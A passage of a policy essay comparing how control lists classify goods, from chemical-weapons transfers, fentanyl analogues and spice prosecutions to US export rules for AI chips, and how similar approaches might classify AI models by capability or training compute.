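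The 2019 figures in Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) give a rate of 71 per cent. The new customs codes took effect in 2022, between the two years compared, and made no visible difference to the rate. This is weak evidence about the codes, because many discrepancies have nothing to do with them.

These figures don't show how much of the gap comes from misclassification. OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) calls misidentified chemicals "a common source" of discrepancies and drafting errors one of the most frequent, but gives no number for either. Discrepancies also arise when goods leave in December and arrive in January, or because "1,500 tonnes" means one and a half tonnes in some countries and fifteen hundred in others. Rautenbach and Kumar add two more causes, weak national laws and a lack of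 awareness among traders and customs officers.

One misidentified shipment can produce two or more discrepancies, because its tonnage is left out of one chemical's total and added to another's. In an example in the OPCW's guidance, one state reports exporting 55 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical and its partner reports importing 20. The exporter then finds that 20 of the 55 tonnes were a different chemical. This reduces the gap from 35 tonnes to 15, which is still unexplained but is below the 30-tonne threshold, so the OPCW no longer counts it as a discrepancy.

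CAS numbers can cause discrepancies even when both states have identified the goods correctly. In another example, the exporter reports 58 tonnes of a mixture under the mixture's own CAS number, while the importer reports the two ingredients separately, as 22.6 and 35.4 tonnes. The totals agree, but a comparison by CAS number shows three discrepancies.

Reports on Schedule 1 chemicals match much better. Both governments had notified and declared 28 of the 29 transfers in 2023. Because both must give the OPCW advance notice of each shipment, they have to agree on what it is before it moves. The small number of transfers and the specialised laboratories involved must help too. Requiring such notice for Schedule 3 chemicals would be far more work, since members reported moving about 569,000 tonnes of them that year.

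### Drug precursors

The United Nations Commission on Narcotic Drugs decides which drug precursors governments must control. In March 2022 it added three precursors of fentanyl and its analogues, on the recommendation of the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), which monitors the drug treaties. Two of the three are close chemical relatives, and according to INCB this was the first time the Commission had addressed the issue of such relatives.

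Controlling related precursors together makes it harder for traffickers to switch from one to another, and naming each one keeps the check simple for officers. This approach covers only the chemicals that somebody has thought to list, which is one reason the INCB presses governments for full reports on illicit manufacture. Customs codes can follow the same pattern. At the INCB's request, the 2022 edition of the Harmonized System gave separate subheadings to fentanyls and their derivatives and to two fentanyl precursors.

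China controls fentanyl-related drugs as a class, but it lists precursors individually. In May 2026, it raised the number that need a permit for export to the United States, Canada and Mexico from 13 to 16 (Yang, 2026, *China updates export control list of precursor chemicals*). A Chinese officer applying that rule needs only the chemical's name and its destination. The difference makes sense because few people have a lawful reason to buy a new fentanyl analogue, whereas controlling precursors as a broad class could burden many legitimate buyers.

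### What portable devices can detect

All these checks depend on the papers being accurate. An officer can use a portable device to find out what is in a package, and GAO's 2026 report on street drugs examined the main types. US customs officers carry Raman and infrared instruments, which shine light on a sample and compare its response with a library of stored patterns. Both work best on fairly pure substances and have trouble with complex mixtures and small amounts. Raman instruments can also identify some drugs through transparent packaging.

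The library of patterns is a list of named substances, so, like a control list, it can miss new ones. If nobody has added a new fentanyl analogue to the library, the device may give an inconclusive result.

Portable mass spectrometers turn a sample into charged particles and sort them by mass and charge. They too usually compare the result with stored patterns. The manufacturer of one device told GAO that the device can identify a substance as a fentanyl analogue without having that analogue's pattern on file. If so, it would suit a class entry well, since an officer would need to know only that the substance belongs to the family. But the analogues it identifies might not be exactly those the law covers.

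Test strips for drugs work much like COVID-19 tests. They are cheap and fast, but they can react to substances other than the target, and their quality depends on how they are made. Four of the state and local laboratories GAO consulted are in places that discourage officers from using the strips in the field because of doubts about safety or reliability. DEA officials told GAO that validating the strips and running them on known positive and negative samples for comparison can reduce some of these problems. Colour tests use a chemical that changes colour when it reacts with certain kinds of drug. Unrelated substances can produce the same colour, so forensic laboratories use these tests for screening and then confirm the result with another method.

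A device's error rate depends on the sample, the operator and the age of the library. A trial with trained chemists and clean samples will probably show a lower error rate than the device would have at a busy port.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very accurate device can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1 shipment in 10,000 contains a controlled chemical, and that a device detects 99 per cent of these shipments and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the others.

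If officers test a million shipments and 100 contain a controlled chemical, the device detects 99 of them. It also raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the other 999,900, or 9,999 shipments. About 1 in 100 of the 10,098 alarms is therefore correct. The owners of the 9,999 wrongly flagged shipments wait for a laboratory to clear their goods.

If *p* is the share of shipments that are controlled, *s* the share of those that the device catches, and *f* its false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

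*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Detecting every controlled shipment, instead of 99 per cent of them, would add one correct alarm to the 99. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 would reduce false alarms to about 100, so about half of all alarms would be correct.

Officers can get the same improvement with the same device by testing fewer shipments. If risk profiling and document checks pick out a group in which 1 shipment in 100 is controlled, 10,000 tests produce 99 correct alarms and 99 false ones. However, controlled shipments outside that group go untested. Retesting each shipment that triggers an alarm also helps, provided the second test is prone to different errors from the first. Two instruments that use the same library are likely to misidentify the same substances.

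The same arithmetic applies to tests of AI models. A dangerous level of hacking ability may be fairly common among the few most advanced models, in which case most alarms would be correct. It would be very rare among the huge number of smaller models that people share online. If a test wrongly flagged 1 per cent of those, most of its alarms would be false, and the developers of the harmless models it flagged would have to wait for a second opinion.

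## Asking experts to judge similarity

Families of structures and lists of names share a weakness. They have to be written before a substance goes on sale, so sellers can read them and pick something just outside. Sellers of "spice", plant material laced with synthetic drugs that imitate cannabis, did this for years. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Felman, Yanes and Breslow (2024), lawyers for two spice manufacturers, recount the sequence from government testimony. Most spice contained JWH-018 until the DEA put that compound in Schedule I in March 2011. The industry switched to AM-2201, then switched again when Congress was about to list AM-2201 in July 2012, this time to two near-identical compounds, UR-144 and XLR-11. The DEA did not list those two until May 2013.

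Some people conclude that a legislature should say only that a substance is controlled if it is close enough to a controlled one, and let a court decide each case with help from experts. No drafter can foresee every variant, but a court examines the variant after it exists. The court can also weigh structure and effect together, leaving out a molecule that a tiny change has made inert and including one that still works as before despite a larger change.

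A court can also consider the seller's behaviour. Writing for the Ninth Circuit appeals court in *United States v. Galecki*, Judge Collins (2023) describes how the spice company Zencense called its product potpourri, labelled it "not for human consumption" and charged more than 90 times the price of ordinary potpourri. Under its sales script, staff were to ask new retailers whether they sold pipes, and to end the call if they didn't. A saleswoman testified that the company knew it was "just staying one step ahead of legality".

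### The US analogue law

Congress adopted this approach in the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986. The definition of an analogue has three clauses. The first requires a chemical structure "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II. The second requires a stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect substantially similar to or greater than that of such a drug. The third requires only that the seller claim or intend such an effect.

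The definition joins its clauses with "or", so a literal reading would cover a substance chemically unlike any listed drug if the seller promised a similar high. Most courts therefore require a similar structure plus either a similar effect or a claim of one, as Collins notes, and the government has accepted that reading.

The law treats an analogue intended for human consumption as a Schedule I drug, even when the drug it resembles is in the less strict Schedule II. A copy can therefore be more tightly controlled than the original. According to a later opinion on Justia, the Sixth Circuit, another appeals court, found "substantially similar" precise enough partly because the consumption requirement protects other uses. The opinion gives growing crystals as an example of a legitimate use.

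### What the seller has to know

Stephen McFadden sold "bath salts", powders with effects like those of cocaine and methamphetamine, to a video store in Charlottesville, Virginia. Some packages were labeled as containing no listed drugs or their analogues. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict McFadden if he had knowingly distributed a substance with such effects and intended people to consume it.

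In *McFadden v. United States* (2015, reproduced on FindLaw), the Supreme Court held that this was not enough and that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew he was dealing with a controlled substance. They can show either that he knew the drug laws covered it, even if he did not know what it was, or that he knew the features that make it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the 1986 law. The Court sent the case back for the appeals court to decide whether the faulty instruction had mattered.

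The second way is awkward for a law that relies on judgement. A heroin dealer can know that the powder is heroin, but a seller of XLR-11 can't look up whether it is "substantially similar" to JWH-018. Felman and colleagues quote an appeals court as saying that a defendant cannot know for certain in advance whether a substance is an analogue, because the jury decides that at trial. They add that the government does not publish which substances it regards as analogues.

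Prosecutors often use a seller's conduct to prove knowledge. Zencense kept secret storage units and imported XLR-11 from China under false labels. One of its owners, Charles Ritchie, showed a DEA agent round the Florida premises and gave him samples, but Collins points out that he did so only after a raid on the company's Nevada warehouse. Such evidence can identify a seller who is hiding something, but it is less help to an honest seller trying to work out whether a chemical is controlled.

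### Chemists on both sides

In spring 2012, the DEA section that decides which substances are analogues asked Arthur Berrier, a senior research chemist in the agency's forensic office, to compare UR-144 with JWH-018. He concluded that their structures were not substantially similar, but the section later decided that they were.

JWH-018 and UR-144 share a core called an indole. JWH-018 has a naphthyl group (two flat rings joined along one side) attached to this core, while UR-144 has a ring of three carbon atoms carrying four methyl groups. XLR-11 is UR-144 with a fluorine atom in place of one hydrogen, and the government treated XLR-11 and UR-144 as the same substance.

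Prosecutors in Virginia charged Ritchie and his partner, Benjamin Galecki. The first jury could not agree on any count. The defence wanted Berrier to testify, but the government said his opinion was part of the DEA's confidential deliberations, and the trial judge agreed. The second jury reported that it was "basically hung" on substantial similarity. The judge urged the jurors to keep trying, and they convicted.

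The Fourth Circuit appeals court threw out the convictions twice. Judge Shedd (2018), in *United States v. Ritchie*, found that the government had already disclosed Berrier's opinion in other cases and that anyone could read it online. The trial judge then ruled that Berrier would only have repeated what two defence chemists had said. In 2019 the Fourth Circuit disagreed and ordered a new trial. Prosecutors had attacked those chemists as paid witnesses, and they could not have attacked Berrier that way. He could also have shown jurors that the DEA's own scientists disagreed. The court did not decide who was right about the chemistry.

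In a separate Nevada case, Berrier did testify, and the jury still convicted both men over XLR-11. Each received 20 years, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the drug convictions. According to Felman and colleagues, a Texas jury acquitted a retailer of Zencense's products on every analogue charge. Of four juries that considered XLR-11, one could not agree, two convicted and one acquitted.

Those outcomes can't be attributed to disagreement about chemistry alone, because a jury gives no reasons and may acquit a defendant for lack of knowledge. The same caution applies to a stranger result in Nevada, where the jury acquitted Ritchie and Galecki on the counts involving AM-2201. That compound is JWH-018 with one fluorine atom in place of a hydrogen, so it is much closer in structure to JWH-018 than XLR-11 is.

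The experts in Nevada agreed on what the molecules were but disagreed about which differences mattered. Gregory Endres, for the prosecution, stressed that the molecules had an identical core. He said the naphthyl group can help a molecule bind to the body's cannabinoid receptors but isn't necessary for binding. Gregory Dudley, for the defence, said replacing that group was a significant change.

According to the petition by Felman and colleagues, Endres conceded that "substantially similar" has no scientific definition, that he had used his own criteria, and that reasonable chemists differ. He also considered physical and chemical properties that the DEA's chemists leave out. The petition is partisan, but it cites the trial record and has some support from elsewhere. In *The Smoke Shop, LLC v. United States* (vLex, 2013), a federal court in Wisconsin wrote that the "overwhelming weight" of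 scientific opinion was against similarity for both UR-144 and XLR-11.

The Nevada judge told jurors that "substantially similar" had only its everyday meaning. That instruction weakens the case for expert judgement as the United States practises it, because the experts only advise the twelve laypeople who make the decision.

Judges have more freedom at sentencing, where substantial similarity also matters under federal guidelines. In a case about methylone, one of the drugs McFadden sold, Judge McAvoy (2017) read a report from the defence's expert and the government's reply, then obtained a report from an independent chemist. A neutral expert avoids the problem of paid witnesses, but another judge's expert may still disagree. Beardslee (2012), testifying for public defenders, said expert opinions in several courts showed "no unified scientific view" on which listed drug the stimulant BZP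 resembled. A standing panel, like the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, could at least give every court the same answer.

### What a similarity score can add

Chemists can compute how similar two molecules are. In one common method, a program lists the small structural fragments in each molecule, then divides the number of fragments that both contain by the number that at least one contains. If the first molecule has *a* fragments, the second has *b*, and they share *c*, the score is

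*c* / (*a* + *b* − *c*).

The Tanimoto coefficient of two molecules is the number of fragments they share divided by the number of distinct fragments in the pair. It runs from 0, for nothing in common, to 1, for identical lists. If two molecules have 40 and 36 fragments and share 24, their score is 24/52, or about 0.46. A program that uses broader fragments might find 20 and 18, with 15 in common, which would give the same pair a score of 15/23, or about 0.65.

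A law could name a program for measuring similarity and set a cut-off. Every laboratory would then get the same answer, and sellers could check a chemical before selling it, which they can't do under the 1986 law. But someone would still have to choose the program and the cut-off, and chemistry doesn't determine either.

A score like this also doesn't show which fragments affect how a molecule acts in the body. Jordan Trecki, a DEA pharmacologist, told the Nevada jury about "activity cliffs", where one structural change makes a drug stop working. Two molecules that differ by such a change can have a very high score but quite different effects.

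In a 2004 case that Collins discusses, two substances were identical apart from two atoms, and prosecutors argued that this overlap was enough by itself to make them similar. The Second Circuit declined to make that a general rule, because a difference of one or two atoms might radically change what a substance does in another case.

Collins built on that decision. He treats two structures as substantially similar if they share a significant core and their remaining differences do not materially change the substance's relevant characteristics. Felman and colleagues object that the indole core is very common in medicines and in nature, so sharing it proves little, and that the rest of the test merely repeats the effect requirement. This is a strong objection, since similar structure is supposed to be a separate requirement. Collins replies in part that the effect requirement limits how far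 the law reaches, and he allows other ways of proving similarity.

If an AI treaty covered "any model substantially similar to a listed one", the comparison would have to rest entirely on behaviour, since people can't tell what a model can do from its weights. The drafters could at least specify which listed model to compare against. The Nevada jury had to compare XLR-11 with JWH-018 in both structure and effect, so the prosecution could not match its structure to one drug and its effect to another.

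### Listing the changes instead

Under the DEA's 2018 order on fentanyl-related substances, which Congress made permanent in 2025, experts no longer have to judge similarity for one family of drugs. A chemist now checks whether a substance differs from fentanyl only in the ways the order's definition lists. According to GAO, the DEA based the definition on one that the United Kingdom has used since 1986, the year Congress chose the similarity test.

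The definition does not mention effect. DEA officials told GAO that including effect would have left the status of every new substance uncertain until someone had tested it. Officials at the Department of Health and Human Services saw an advantage in including it, because fewer harmless substances would end up in Schedule I and need removing later. Congress had combined structure and effect in 2012, when it defined synthetic cannabinoids by five structural families together with activity at the cannabinoid receptor.

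The order made prosecution much easier. Under the analogue law, prosecutors needed several expert witnesses to persuade each jury that a substance resembled fentanyl in structure and effect. Under the class rule, they have to prove what the substance is, which can be difficult for a new one, and that it fits the definition. The order did not change what they must prove about the defendant's knowledge, as the Congressional Research Service's *An Expiration Date for Temporary Control of Fentanyl Analogues* (2025) explains.

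Civil rights and criminal justice groups objected that defendants could no longer argue that a substance had no effect like fentanyl's, and so might go to prison over something harmless. Federal public defenders added that harmful analogues were already illegal under the 1986 law. If they are right, the class rule mainly makes cases easier to prove and bans any harmless substances in the class.

Prosecutors have seldom used the class rule, as far as the figures show. They had brought eight cases under it by December 2020. According to the Congressional Research Service, courts sentenced two people in such cases in fiscal year 2019 and one in 2020, compared with 126 and 122 for trafficking in fentanyl analogues of all kinds. The total for all analogues rose to 348 in 2024, but there are no separate published figures for class-rule cases after 2020.

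There may have been so few cases because the rule deterred traffickers from making new analogues, as DEA officials believe. Another possible reason is that the rule was hardly needed, since the DEA had just named the most common analogues individually and traffickers were mostly selling fentanyl itself.

### Class members that may be harmless or useful

GAO did not identify any member of the class with little or no opioid effect. The 15 that health officials had analysed were all active. The officials thought others might be inactive, but they were not sure they could ever evaluate the whole class, because it has so many members.

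There is better evidence that the definition covers useful drugs. GAO counted 31 fentanyl analogues that would fit the definition if the DEA had not already scheduled them by name. Five of them, including the surgical painkiller remifentanil, are in Schedule II because doctors use them. These five are outside the class only because it excludes substances with their own entries, so an equally useful new drug that fit the definition would start in Schedule I.

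In 2019 a group of federal agencies recommended a class-wide rule and a quick way to remove substances found to have little or no potential for abuse. Congress enacted the rule but not the quick removal process, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025). Some offences involving the class carry mandatory minimum sentences, and a substance can leave the class only through the ordinary procedure or a new law. But the act made research easier by letting some scientists already registered for Schedule I or II drugs start work within 30 days of notifying the DEA.

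The class also leaves out some dangerous drugs, such as fentanyl analogues with changes that the definition doesn't list and opioids unrelated to fentanyl. Prosecutors can still use the 1986 law for these. The law remains in use for other drugs too, and the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Koffie* (2026) concerns an appeal against convictions that include distributing an analogue. But the 1986 law only covers drugs with a structure similar to a scheduled drug's, so neither law covers an opioid with a new structure until the DEA or Congress adds it to a schedule.

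## Letting the owner classify first and the state rule on request

Someone who sells a new drug in the United States may not learn whether it was an analogue of a controlled drug until a jury decides. Exporters of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, must determine whether the goods are controlled before shipping them. Under self-classification, the firm decides this itself unless it asks the government for a ruling, and the government checks only a few of the firms' decisions.

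Supporters of this arrangement argue first that the maker knows the product. Many entries cover parts "specially designed" for a controlled machine, and a firm that designs a pump knows what it designed each part for. An official would have to ask the firm anyway. Self-classification also puts the blame for a mistake on whoever was best placed to avoid it.

The other argument for letting the owner classify first is the volume of trade. US firms exported $8.5 billion of goods under dual-use licences in fiscal year 2023, only 0.4 per cent of all exports by value, according to the *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023* of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs these controls. Another 0.9 per cent left under exceptions to the licence rules. Nearly everything else left without any BIS licence, mostly because the exporter had concluded that it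 didn't need one. BIS had 585 funded positions in fiscal year 2024, by GAO's count, and its staff also handle licences and investigations.

This argument is a little overstated, because the class belongs to the product, not the shipment, so one ruling on a pump would cover every pump of that model. But BIS already struggles with the few thousand products a year that exporters ask about.

### How a US exporter classifies a product

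The exporter first determines which department has jurisdiction. If the State Department's list of weapons and other defence articles describes the product, the exporter must deal with that department. The Commerce Department's rules cover most other goods.

The exporter then consults the Commerce Control List, which has ten categories, such as electronics (3) and computers (4). Each category has the same five groups, A to E, for equipment and components, production equipment, materials, software and technology. An entry's code begins with its category and group, so 3A090 is an entry for electronic components. The exporter compares the product with the entry's technical parameters, such as speed or accuracy, and reads the notes, which can widen or narrow the entry. One note to 3A090 excludes less powerful chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres.

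Owners need to check a product again if it contains a controlled part. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) rewrote 3A090, it also added paragraphs to nine other entries to show which products are controlled because of the chips they contain.

If no entry fits, the product belongs to a residual category called EAR99. The exporter still has to consider the destination, the buyer and the intended use. An EAR99 product may need a licence if the buyer is under sanctions, and a product in a control entry may not need one if it is going to a close ally.

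### Asking for a ruling

To get a classification ruling, an exporter sends the product's specifications to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The regulation, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Processing of Classification Requests and Advisory Opinions*, gives BIS 14 calendar days to answer. In fiscal year 2008, BIS handled 6,629 requests in an average of 33 days. The average was 141 days in fiscal year 2022, according to BIS's *FY 2022 Annual Report*, and 201 days the year after, when BIS closed 3,700 requests. The main text of BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* has no newer figure.

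BIS took an average of 38 days to process a licence application in fiscal year 2023, so an exporter could typically get permission to ship in a fifth of the time it took to find out whether it needed permission. For a firm with a customer waiting, the right to ask for a ruling is therefore less useful than it looks, and the firm will usually rely on its own judgement or apply for a licence to be safe.

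A classification ruling protects an exporter only for the product described in the request, and it doesn't settle which department has jurisdiction. The State Department decides that in a commodity jurisdiction ruling, after consulting other departments. An applicant who has waited 45 days may ask for faster treatment. BIS gave its recommendation on 248 commodity jurisdiction requests in fiscal year 2022 and 191 in 2023.

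The European Union has a single list of dual-use goods, in Regulation 2021/821, but the member states apply it. Germany's export control office, BAFA, can tell exporters whether a product is on the list, or confirm in a "zero notice" that a particular planned export needs no licence. In South Korea, exporters can classify a product themselves or ask the Korean Security Agency of Trade and Industry for an expert ruling, which is valid for two years. An expiry date is sensible when governments revise their lists often.

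### Scoring a chip

Entry 3A090 covers advanced chips, including those that train and run AI models. It suits self-classification unusually well because most of the work is arithmetic. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out the formula for a chip's total processing performance:

score = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

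MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate steps the chip could theoretically perform per second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Manufacturers count this as two operations in their datasheets, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed they advertise. The bit length is the number of bits in each number the chip multiplies. If the chip can work with several bit lengths, the exporter must use whichever gives the highest score, and if it has several processing units, the exporter adds their scores. Some chips can run faster by skipping zeros, but that extra speed doesn't count.

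Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 990 × 16 = 15,840. Its H20, a slower chip for the Chinese market, performs 148 trillion, so its score is 148 × 16 = 2,368. *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* gives the same two scores and a score of 5,120 for Huawei's 910B, which shows that someone other than a chip's maker can apply the formula.

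The entry also uses performance density, which is the score divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres. Both Nvidia chips have about 814 square millimetres of it, so their densities are about 19.5 and 2.9. A data-centre chip falls within 3A090 if it meets any of four tests:

| Test | Requirement | H200 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a.1 | Score of 4,800 or more | Met | Score too low |
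| a.2 | Score of 1,600 or more, density of 5.92 or more | Met | Density too low |
| b.1 | Score from 2,400 to below 4,800, density from 1.6 to below 5.92 | Score and density too high | Score too low |
| b.2 | Score of 1,600 or more, density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | Density too high | Density too low |

The H20 falls 32 points, or 1.3 per cent, short of the threshold in test b.1. It falls outside b.2 only because its silicon area is so large. A chip of the same speed with less than 740 square millimetres of silicon would have a density above 3.2 and meet that test. Before the H20 went into mass production, SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line".

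Nvidia was right that the H20 fell outside 3A090. The weakness was in the entry's formula, which leaves out memory speed, even though memory speed matters a great deal for inference (running a finished model). The H100, an older restricted chip, has almost seven times the H20's score, but SemiAnalysis found the H20 more than 20 per cent faster at running language models.

Control lists have used performance formulas for decades, and the formulas go out of date. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2006) replaced its measure of computer performance after the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which about 40 states coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods, agreed on a new one. BIS rewrote control-list entry 3A090 only a year after creating it.

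### A licence requirement by letter

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. According to a filing by Nvidia, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20 in memory bandwidth, in the speed of its links to other chips, or in a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a supercomputer.

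The letter didn't change the H20's classification. US rules allow BIS to tell an individual exporter that a product needs a licence for certain destinations or uses, even if the control list doesn't require one. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, argued that BIS could block the H20 in this way under its existing rule on supercomputers. The EU regulation gives national authorities a similar power over unlisted goods that may be meant for certain weapons programmes or military uses.

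A letter takes effect quickly, and competitors don't see a draft to design around. But it binds only the firm that receives it, and a rival with a similar chip may not know the letter exists. It also removes the main advantage of a numerical threshold, which is that a firm can work out in advance what it may sell. Nvidia designed a chip to fit the published limits and then needed a licence anyway.

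The policy has changed several times since. In July 2025 the administration signalled that it might allow H20 sales after all (Fortune, 2025). In December it announced that it would allow sales of the far more powerful H200 for a 25 per cent fee, according to a legal summary on JD Supra.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. BIS normally refuses licences to send such chips to China, but it now considers applications case by case if the chip scores below 21,000 and has a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth now affects how BIS treats an application, but not whether a chip falls within 3A090, which still covers the H200.

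The January rule also relies less on the exporter's word. An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test samples from each shipment and confirm the specifications in the application. The laboratory chooses the samples and must have no financial interest in the deal.

According to House committee records, BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, though the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). Nvidia later sold some, and its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced on 17 November that sales had reached $2.4 billion but that shipments had stopped (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its next forecast (Betz, *Nvidia halts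 China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026). Later that week the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions (ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026).

### When the exporter is not the designer

The argument that the owner knows best is weaker for a foundry, which makes chips to other firms' designs. Under a January 2025 rule, foundries and chip-packaging companies that export an advanced chip must presume that it falls within the strictest part of 3A090. They can overcome the presumption with a statement of the chip's score and density from a designer that BIS has approved or that meets certain conditions, such as being headquartered in Taiwan or an allied country. They can also show that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, if the foundry packaged it outside China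 or an approved company packaged it.

Statements from designers that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) hasn't approved were due to carry less weight from April 2026, but BIS (2026) postponed the change to 31 December. After that, they will count only if the designer has applied for approval, and then only for 180 days. The owner still classifies first, but BIS decides which owners' statements a foundry may rely on.

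### Do owners classify correctly?

A firm that puts its product in too low a class can sell it at once, while any penalty is uncertain and may be years away. Heavy penalties are meant to offset this incentive. BIS can impose a civil penalty without proving intent, and the maximum is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum of more than $300,000, whichever is greater. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. Firms that report their own violations can expect more lenient treatment, and since 2023 BIS has treated a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor.

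Civil and criminal penalties in BIS cases rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But the largest recent cases that BIS highlights, against Cadence Design Systems and Applied Materials, concerned sales to forbidden buyers, so the totals are poor evidence of how often BIS catches a firm that has chosen the wrong entry.

Errors in the other direction are even harder to see. A nervous firm may put its product in too strict a class and give up sales that the law allowed. Unlike an importer with detained goods, it has no government decision to challenge.

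The closest thing to an audit is BIS's reviews of firms that export less sensitive military items, which moved from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's. BIS found no violations in 75 per cent of 183 reviews in fiscal year 2022 and in 86 per cent of 79 reviews the next year. The reviews also cover record-keeping and filing errors, and BIS doesn't explain how it chose the firms, so the figures can't be used to calculate an error rate for classification.

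BIS also classifies products after the fact, when investigators want to know whether an export needed a licence. It completed 3,411 of these determinations in fiscal year 2023, almost as many as the 3,700 exporter requests it closed.

More checking would need many more staff, or better tools. *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that verifying a classification takes as much effort as making one. The institute gave an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, example products to classify. The model recognised an Nvidia circuit board from a picture and combined rules from different parts of the regulations, but it sometimes relied on hints in the question. The test was too small to yield an error rate, and the institute recommends a pilot programme at BIS.

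If such a system proved reliable, a shortage of officials would no longer justify self-classification. The maker's knowledge still would, because the AI would depend on documents the maker supplied.

### One product, two rulings

States that share a control list can still classify the same product differently. US regulations define "specially designed" at length and exclude screws, washers, springs and similar small parts, whatever machine they were made for. The EU regulation has no such definition. An unusual bolt for a controlled machine might therefore be uncontrolled in the United States while a European authority considers it specially designed.

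Even within the EU, a national ruling on a dual-use product doesn't bind the other member states. A firm with factories in two member states could therefore get different rulings on the same product and have to follow each one in its own country. In customs law, by contrast, a binding ruling on a product's tariff code applies throughout the Union.

Nobody knows how often this happens, because BIS treats classification rulings as confidential and most other governments don't publish theirs either. Secrecy protects product designs, but it also prevents other exporters from learning from a ruling or pointing out that it contradicts an earlier one. The importer of paper planners, by contrast, could argue from published court decisions.

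Differences between the lists themselves are easier to see. BIS acknowledges in its 2025 report that US controls on chipmaking equipment still don't match those of some allies, so a machine can be controlled in one country but not in another even when both governments have classified it correctly.

### Encryption

Some encryption products could seriously hinder intelligence agencies, but encryption is so common in software that reviewing every product before export would be unworkable. US rules therefore let exporters classify many ordinary products themselves, provided they include them in a report to BIS each February. Most mass-market products, such as phone apps, no longer have to be reported.

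For more sensitive products, such as powerful network equipment and tools for breaking codes, the exporter must first submit a classification request. It can generally begin exporting to many buyers 30 days later, even if BIS hasn't replied. Some sales still need a licence. BIS handled 1,100 encryption requests in fiscal year 2023, or 30 per cent of all its classification requests.

The annual reports give BIS a list of products whose owners have decided that they don't need prior review. BIS has no such list for most other goods. Officials can check it for mistakes without waiting for a suspicious shipment. The system still depends on exporters to classify their products correctly, because a firm that wrongly chooses the group with lighter requirements avoids the review that would have revealed the error.

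### What an AI developer could and could not classify

An AI developer, like a chipmaker, knows more about its product than any official does, because it has the training records and its own test results, including the bad ones. The United States has already tried treating models as exports of this kind. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security created entry 4E091 for the privately held weights (the numbers that training produces) of certain advanced models. Four months later the bureau announced that it would not enforce the wider rule containing this entry and planned to rescind it.

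A chip's exporter must calculate the chip's score from the highest speed that is theoretically possible, so it can't lower the score by running the chip slowly. A capability category, such as a given level of hacking ability, would have no equivalent formula, so a developer that wanted a low classification for its model could put less effort into elicitation. The rule could require the best result that any competent evaluator could obtain, but nobody can calculate that from a datasheet.

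An outside laboratory would help less with AI models than it does with chips. Two laboratories that test an H200 chip should agree on its speed, but two teams that test a model may get different results because they use different prompts and tools. A government could still override the developer's conclusion, as the United States did when it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026.

The division used for encryption may be easier to borrow. Developers of clearly weaker models could file annual reports, while those with models near the limit would have to submit them for review before release. The drafters would then have to decide what happens if the reviewer is late. An encryption exporter can often ship if BIS hasn't responded within 30 days, and BIS can still stop later shipments. If a developer published a model's weights under the same rule, people could copy them immediately, and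 a later ruling couldn't get the copies back.

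## Classifying AI models by training compute

Training compute is the closest equivalent to a chip's performance score for an AI model. A developer can calculate it from a few facts about the training run, and anyone else with the same facts should get nearly the same number. The calculation doesn't require testing the model, which is a growing advantage. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from the evaluation group METR, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

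Developers know a model's training compute early because they choose how many chips to use, and for how long, before training starts. They can therefore find out which rules will apply while they can still change the plan. They can't lower the figure by making little effort to draw out the model's capabilities, as they could with a test score. A small team that trains a model on a few chips can see from one multiplication that the model is far below any threshold, without testing it.

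California's legislators sought similar advantages in SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI. The Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, it should favour simple definitions that people can apply before they start training and that outsiders can verify.

### Counting the operations

One way to count is from the hardware:

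operations = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the training run achieves, often well under half. The other way is from the model's design:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of words in the training text. For each token, the model multiplies by each parameter and adds the result, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more.

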